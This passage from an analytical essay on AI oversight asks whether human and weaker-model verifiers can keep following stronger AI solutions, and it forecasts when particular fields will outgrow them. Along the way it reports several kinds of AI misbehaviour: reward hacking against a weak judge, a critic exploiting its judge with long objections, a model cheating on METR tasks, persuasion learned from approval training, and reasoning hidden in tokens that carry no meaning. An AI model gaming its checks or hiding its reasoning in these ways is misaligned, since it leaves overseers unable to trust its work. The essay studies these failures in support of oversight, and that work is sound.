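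Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2025), in *Confirmation bias*, studied the more ordinary case in which people know that a model is usually right. They found no overall benefit from either of the two kinds of help they tested, though reading arguments for both answers helped when the model was wrong. In a second study, people who checked the model's answers online became more confident in them, including the wrong ones. Recchia and colleagues also reanalysed an earlier, more optimistic experiment and concluded that people had probably done well partly because they knew things the model didn't, an advantage that shrinks as models improve.

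### Can the verifier keep up?

Verifiers improve too, so the gap need not grow as fast as the solver's ability. A better model can judge the next one, and people can use AI assistants to help them check solutions. But Zhou and colleagues found that a better verifier helped mainly on problems of medium difficulty. On hard mathematics problems, verifiers levelled off at about 65% accuracy, with right and wrong solutions weighted equally. Guessing would score 50%.

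Help from an assistant can make people better at checking facts. Jain, Bridgers and colleagues (2025), in *Human-AI Complementarity*, had people and an AI model check 1,918 sentences written by Gemini for factual errors. Individuals were right 75.1% of the time and the AI 87.7%. But on the 280 sentences where the AI was least sure, a majority vote of people was right 71.3% of the time and the AI 60.5%. Giving people those sentences and the AI the rest raised overall accuracy to 89.3%, or 91.3% when people could also see the search results and quotations the AI had found.

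Showing people the AI's verdict and its confidence made them rely on it too much. Showing them only the quotations helped when the AI was right and did no harm when it was wrong, because people could judge the evidence themselves. This benefit disappeared as people gained practice, and the more directive kinds of help began to make their judgments worse.

In *AI Assistance for Human Review of Default Judgments* (2026), people checked requests for court rulings against defendants who had never responded. An assistant that cited the documents made them faster and 5.3 percentage points more accurate. But in *EduPanel* (2026), experts who reviewed an AI system's assessments of teaching videos caught only 44% of the errors that researchers had planted, and objected to 10% of the correct assessments.

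An assistant may also share the solver's blind spots. *CoworkerBench* (2026) had five models judge office work done by AI agents. They caught 82% of the failures when the work broke at least four requirements, but only 32% when it broke one. Three of the five also caught fewer failures in their own model's work than in other models' work, by 24 to 33 percentage points. A company that uses one model to do and review the work would therefore miss more failures than tests on other models' work suggest.

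Developers can try to get useful criticism from an untrusted model by rewarding it for finding faults. In *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026) trained a Gemini model on competition mathematics, with a weaker model as the judge. When the judge worked alone, the solver's accuracy peaked at 72.6% and then fell, even as the judge's approval kept rising. When the solver also played a critic that argued against each solution, accuracy peaked at 74.7% and stayed near there. Training on the known answers reached 77.3%. A weaker judge was fooled sooner, but another round of argument offset this.

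The critic could also exploit the judge. Without a word limit, it wrote longer and longer objections and won almost every time, whether or not the solution was right. A limit of up to 150 words stopped this, but the researchers acknowledge that it can keep the critic from explaining a real mistake fully enough for the judge to follow.

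## How can one forecast which fields will outgrow weak verifiers?

A field has outgrown a weak verifier when the verifier can't follow typical solutions within its budget, even if it can still test the answers. A journal or a software company would like to know a few years ahead when its reviewers will no longer be able to follow the solutions they receive. Forecasting which field will be next requires early warning signs and an estimate of how fast a field's solutions are growing, because experiments with judges only show how well one verifier can check one solver's work.

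### Five warning signs and their exceptions

Short certificates are a better guide to whether people can trust an answer than to whether they can follow the reasoning, so a lack of them is an unreliable sign that a field will outgrow weak verifiers early. No person can follow the 200-terabyte proof about Pythagorean triples, which has no short certificate. But a win with a queen against a rook has none either, and players learned to follow it with the help of Philidor's target position. Reasoning can also be hard to follow when a short certificate exists. The counterexample to the Jacobian conjecture is a short formula, but checking it gives no hint of how to find it.

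It is a more worrying sign when a conclusion depends on many weak cues at once, because small errors about each can add up to a wrong answer, as they can in protein design. Yet ophthalmologists became much better at telling men's retinas from women's once researchers taught them a list of differences. It probably matters whether a few strong cues largely determine the answer, because people can then follow an approximate version of the reasoning.

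A concept that the verifier lacks is a problem mainly when nobody can put it into words. Four grandmasters chose AlphaZero's moves more often after studying examples of its concepts, but one of those concepts has no useful description in words. By contrast, one definition was enough for an automatic prover to solve Boolos's problem.

Some solutions have steps that a verifier can't check separately. In the new version of Bun, one fault came from two actions that were each correct alone. A program of 780,000 lines has about 300 billion pairs of lines that could in principle conflict. AlphaDev's shorter sorting routine also depends on an earlier step, but programmers can follow it quickly because only one fact matters. Even when steps can be checked separately, checking them isn't enough for understanding. Anyone can check each move of the 584-move chess win against the tables and still not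 know the plan.

When final answers are easy to check, developers can reward correct answers alone. Doing so made solutions largely unintelligible in OpenAI's experiment. But when Lee, Abbasloo and colleagues also rewarded solutions that a smaller model could finish, accuracy rose. Easily checked answers therefore make illegible solutions likely only if developers reward nothing else.

These examples all come from hindsight, so they can't show how much weight each sign deserves. A fair test would score a few dozen fields on these signs now and compare the scores with what reviewers can follow in three years. In several of the exceptions, though, someone found a rule or concept that replaced many steps and that others could learn. A forecaster should therefore check whether people in a field are still finding such shortcuts, and as fast as solutions get longer.

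### Verifier's law

Cheap outcome checks also affect how quickly solvers improve. Jason Wei, in *Asymmetry of verification and verifier’s law*, proposed in 2025 that AI is easier to train on a task the easier it is to verify solutions. Wei calls this "verifier's law" and predicts that AI will solve every task that is both solvable and easy to verify. Training works best when a task has five properties:

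1. Everyone agrees on which solutions are good.
2. Checking a solution takes a few seconds.
3. Many checks can run at the same time.
4. The result of the check closely tracks the quality of the solution.
5. The check can rank solutions instead of only passing or failing them.

One of AlphaEvolve's problems, fitting 11 equal hexagons into the smallest possible larger hexagon, has all five properties. Other tasks are harder to check. Confirming the sum of two 900-digit numbers takes as much work as adding them. Anyone can invent a diet in a minute, but finding out whether it benefits most people would take years. People can sometimes make checking easier by writing an answer key or a thorough set of tests beforehand. A whole field can therefore become easier to check, as mathematics did when volunteers wrote formal definitions in Lean.

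Wei's main evidence was that AI had solved most of the benchmarks proposed so far. But nearly all popular benchmarks are easy to check, so this couldn't show whether AI would do worse on tasks that are hard to check. The law is also hard to refute because it applies only to "solvable" problems, and one can call any problem that AI fails to solve unsolvable.

METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, has since compared the two kinds of task. It published its latest results in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, November 2026). According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), models kept improving rapidly on some tasks but were weaker at tasks requiring judgement than at coding. METR asked models to design new evaluations, and its staff considered none of them useful.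 Models were also worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. Two tasks are a small sample, but the results fit Wei's law.

All five properties are about checking a solution, and none requires people to be able to follow how the solver reached it. If developers reward only what passes the check, the fields where AI improves fastest may be the first where nobody can follow its reasoning, even though people can still test its answers. Chess has been close to this point for years. Mathematics is a partial exception, because a proof assistant can easily check every step as well as the conclusion.

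The answers stay testable only if the solver can't pass the test by cheating. Metavert's *METR Benchmarking* reports that GPT-5.6 Sol cheated on some tasks when METR tried to measure the longest software tasks it could usually complete. The estimate was 11.3 hours if cheating counted as failure, 71 hours if METR left those attempts out, and more than 270 hours if cheating counted as success. METR considered none of these figures reliable. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains that software and staff flag suspicious attempts, which several people then review. So this automatic outcome check still needed people who could follow what the model had done.

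### When outcomes are slow or disputed

In policy and strategy, developers can't reward right answers as they can in mathematics or programming. It can take decades to learn whether a pension reform worked, and even then economists may disagree about what would have happened without it, so developers have to rely on what human or AI judges think of the advice. This should keep a solver's arguments closer to concepts the judges know, so policy and strategy may outgrow weak verifiers later.

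But the same training can also teach a solver to persuade, as it did when Wen and colleagues trained a model on human approval. People might then follow every step of a policy argument and still accept a bad conclusion.

Plausible arguments can be poor guides to slow outcomes even if nobody intends to mislead. *Scientific reasoning does not reliably translate into scientific forecasting in frontier AI* (2026) tested models on scientific advances made after their training data ended. GPT-5.4 correctly answered 79.2% of multiple-choice questions about how an advance would work, compared with 25% expected from guessing. It correctly answered 49.1% of yes-or-no questions about whether an advance would happen, less than the 57% it would have scored by always answering "no". If policy is similar, checking that a policy's proposed mechanism is plausible would do little to show whether the policy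 will work.

Newsroom America reports that the central question is how far progress on checkable tasks carries over to others. A solver trained mainly on mathematics and code may apply its skills to policy questions, but with the same tendency to skip steps. Policy could then outgrow its verifiers even though it never had a good outcome check.

### When does a solution exceed the budget?

A simple model gives a rough date for the crossing. Suppose a typical solution takes the solver $n$ steps, and the verifier needs an average of $E$ smaller steps to follow each one. $E$ is the expansion per step, which plays the same part as the length ratio. If the verifier can check at most $B$ steps, the field has outgrown it when

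$$n\times E>B.$$

If $n$ doubles every $d$ months while $E$ and $B$ stay the same, a solution will need $nE\,2^{t/d}$ steps after $t$ months. This reaches $B$ when

$$t=d\,\log_2\frac{B}{E\,n}.$$

With the illustrative values $n=200$, $E=10$, $B=20{,}000$ and $d=6$, the verifier now needs 2,000 steps, a tenth of its budget. A tenfold increase takes $\log_2 10$, or about 3.32, doublings, so the crossing comes after about 20 months. Halving $E$ to 5 adds one doubling, or six months.

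The same formula gives the effect of other changes. If $E$ itself halves every $h$ months, the crossing time becomes $\log_2(B/En)$ divided by $(1/d-1/h)$.

| Change to the example | Months until the crossing |
|---|---|
| None | 20 |
| $E$ halves once, immediately | 26 |
| $B$ becomes ten times as large | 40 |
| $n$ doubles every 3.6 months | 12 |
| $E$ doubles every 24 months | 16 |
| $E$ halves every 12 months | 40 |
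| $E$ halves every 6 months | never |

A single improvement in teaching or a larger review team only delays when a field outgrows its weak verifiers. Preventing this requires explanations that keep improving as fast as solutions grow.

An average value of $E$ can hide a single step that nobody can explain, which would be enough to stop the verifier. The model also doesn't account for solvers finding much shorter solutions. A reduction like the 220 to 1 shortening of the Riemann proof would cancel nearly eight doublings, or almost four years if each doubling takes six months. The model applies only to following a whole solution, not to a debate in which the judge reads a single path.

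### Where real values could come from

The best-known source for $d$ is METR's time horizon. METR estimates how long human experts take to complete various tasks, mostly in software, then fits a curve to each model's success rate. The 50% time horizon is the task length at which the curve predicts success half the time. METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (January 2026) gave a doubling time of 196.5 days over the whole record and 130.8 days for models since 2023. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) cites a report in The Information that after November's update the horizon was doubling about every 3.6 months. Models such as GPT-6 Astra could complete tasks that take a person about a work week.

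A forecaster who used that figure for $d$ would get the 12 months in the table instead of 20. But a task that takes a person twice as long need not have a solution with twice as many steps, or even be twice as hard. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalysed 228 tasks and 26 AI systems and found that difficulty for AI hardly rises between tasks of 2 and 30 minutes. Going from 3-minute tasks to 30-minute ones was therefore much easier for AI than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases.

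The doubling time is more certain than the horizons. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) accounted for uncertainty in the human completion times, and the doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version of the analysis. The horizons could be off by a factor of 2.3 in either direction if METR's estimates of human times were consistently too high or too low. In the example, a 10% error in $d$ would move the crossing by two months, and a 2.3-fold error in $n$ would move it by about seven months.

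A larger doubt is whether the trend holds outside METR's tests. METR chose tasks with clear instructions and automatic scoring, and says performance drops substantially when people judge the work as a whole. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compares extrapolations of METR's chart with data on how OpenAI and Google use AI internally. For 80% success, the extrapolated horizons were 33 times as long as OpenAI's and 41 times as long as Google's. OpenAI's internal horizon also grew much more slowly from June to October than extrapolated. Naam lists possible objections, including that some internal tasks may be impossible and that Anthropic, which publishes less data, may be far ahead. If solutions in ordinary work doubled only once a year, the crossing in the example would come after 40 months.

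METR has found similar exponential trends in other fields, but with very different time horizons, so each field needs its own estimates. METR excludes tasks that people could easily split into independent pieces. For example, it counts a thousand one-hour mathematics problems as one-hour tasks. This exclusion makes the horizon more relevant to verifiers, since a team can divide up a thousand separate checks but not one long argument whose steps depend on each other.

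Researchers can find $n$ by counting steps directly in formal proofs and, less precisely, in programs. They can estimate $B$ from reviewers' speed and available time. For example, a programmer who reviews 300 lines an hour has a budget of at most about 2,400 lines in an eight-hour day.

$E$ is the hardest to measure. Researchers could have a solver expand its solutions until a specified verifier accepts the correct ones and rejects similar wrong ones, then compare the solutions' lengths before and after.

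$E$ may fall as solvers learn to explain, as OpenAI's solver did when trained against a small verifier, or as verifiers learn new concepts such as Cook's definitions. But $E$ may rise if solvers write down fewer of their steps. *Capable yet Parsimonious* (2026) compared four leading models' reasoning on competition mathematics and found that Astra wrote much less in total, though its individual pieces of reasoning weren't unusually short. Counting only Astra's written steps would therefore make $n$ look smaller without making the solution easier to follow.

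### How earlier forecasts have fared

The best-known forecast about unreadable reasoning comes from *AI 2027*, a scenario published in April 2025. In March 2027 of the scenario, the leading company's models stop relying on written text to remember their thoughts and switch to latent reasoning, which the scenario calls "neuralese". A passage quoted in *An idea for avoiding neuralese architectures* compares earlier models to a person with short-term memory loss who has to keep writing everything down. *My AI Predictions for 2027* instead forecast that language models would still reason in text in 2027.

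Neither forecast is due yet. The closest public match to the scenario is GPT-6 Astra, which reportedly uses looping, but no public evidence shows that it carries its internal state from one token to the next, as the scenario requires. Opaque serial depth in open models has grown only slowly. The rival forecast also predicted broad agreement that language models were levelling off, but METR's trend shows no sign of levelling off.

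Hidden reasoning does not always require a new architecture. *Not All LLM Reasoning is Visible in the Chain-of-Thought* (2026) found that leading models already do useful computation in tokens that carry no meaning. It predicts that this will become more reliable in larger models, partly for economic reasons. Chips can process many of the tokens a model is given at once, but the model has to write new ones one at a time, which depends more on memory speed. Chip makers have been improving computing speed faster than memory speed, so developers have a reason to prefer reasoning that requires writing fewer tokens.

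Forecasts of the general pace of AI have been wrong in both directions. AI Futures' *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (2026), by the group behind the scenario, found that measurable progress in 2025 was about 65% as fast as predicted. The result depends partly on which forecast is graded. METR's 80% horizon for coding was growing at 1.04 times the pace in the group's central model, but only 0.66 times the pace in the group's published graph, which contained an error. An outside review, *AI 2027 Tracker*, checked 53 predictions after a year. It rated 27 as confirmed, ahead of schedule or on track; four as behind; and nine as not yet testable.

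Ajeya Cotra's *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (2026) describes an error in the other direction. In January 2026, the longest 50% time horizon was about five hours, and Cotra, who now works at METR, predicted about 24 hours by the end of the year, with a likely range of 15 to 40. By early March, METR had estimated about 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6, with an uncertainty range of 5.3 to 66 hours, and Cotra considered the forecast much too low. The work-week horizon reported in November is near the top of Cotra's range, although METR had changed its tasks by then.

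Errors of this size matter for the crossing date. If growth ran at 65% of the assumed pace, the 20 months in the example would become 31. These forecasts concern what models can do or where they do it, but a forecast about weak verifiers would also need data on how well people and small models follow solutions. Researchers have so far collected such data only in scattered experiments.

### What to measure each year

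Researchers could repeat the following measurements in each field. The last column gives existing results where available, though none comes from a yearly series.

| Indicator | How to measure it | Existing result |
|---|---|---|
| Verifier accuracy | Show similar reviewers right solutions and similar wrong ones, with a fixed time limit | Nearly twice as many errors after OpenAI trained a solver only for right answers |
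| Expansion per step | Compare the solver's own solution with the shortest one the verifier can follow | About 4 between the two editions of the Riemann proof, not yet tested on readers |
| Legibility tax | Compare solvers trained with and without a reward for legibility | 20 points on grade-school mathematics |
| Unread work | Count accepted work that no person reviewed | 32% of changes at one software company, up from 11% |
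| Delay in explanation | Record the time from a result to an explanation that people can follow | Under two months for a derivation of the Jacobian counterexample |
| Hidden reasoning | Estimate the time horizon when a model must answer immediately | Probably 15 to 40 minutes for Astra |
| Gain from teaching | Test people on new problems before and after an explanation | From 25% to 47% for four grandmasters |
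| Cheating | Count passed outcome checks that reviewers reject after reading the work | METR found enough with GPT-5.6 Sol to make its horizon unreliable |

Verifier accuracy is the most direct measure, but it can fall for reasons other than compressed reasoning. Each year's test should therefore include a fixed set of problems as well as current ones, new reviewers trained the same way as the previous year's, and some solutions with the missing steps filled in.

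Some fields need their own measurement. In protein design, researchers could test whether a model's stated reasons predict the result of a new assay, as Shanehsazzadeh did with mouse proteins. In games, they could test whether a club player who has been given an explanation finds the right move in a similar position. In software, they could ask a reviewer to predict what a changed program will do with an unusual input.

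In policy, researchers could ask a solver for dated predictions and its reasons for them, then record which reasons experts find convincing before the outcomes are known. They could later check whether the predictions with convincing reasons came true more often. Many outcomes would take years to observe, but short-term predictions, such as how many people will use a new benefit in its first six months, would give some evidence sooner.
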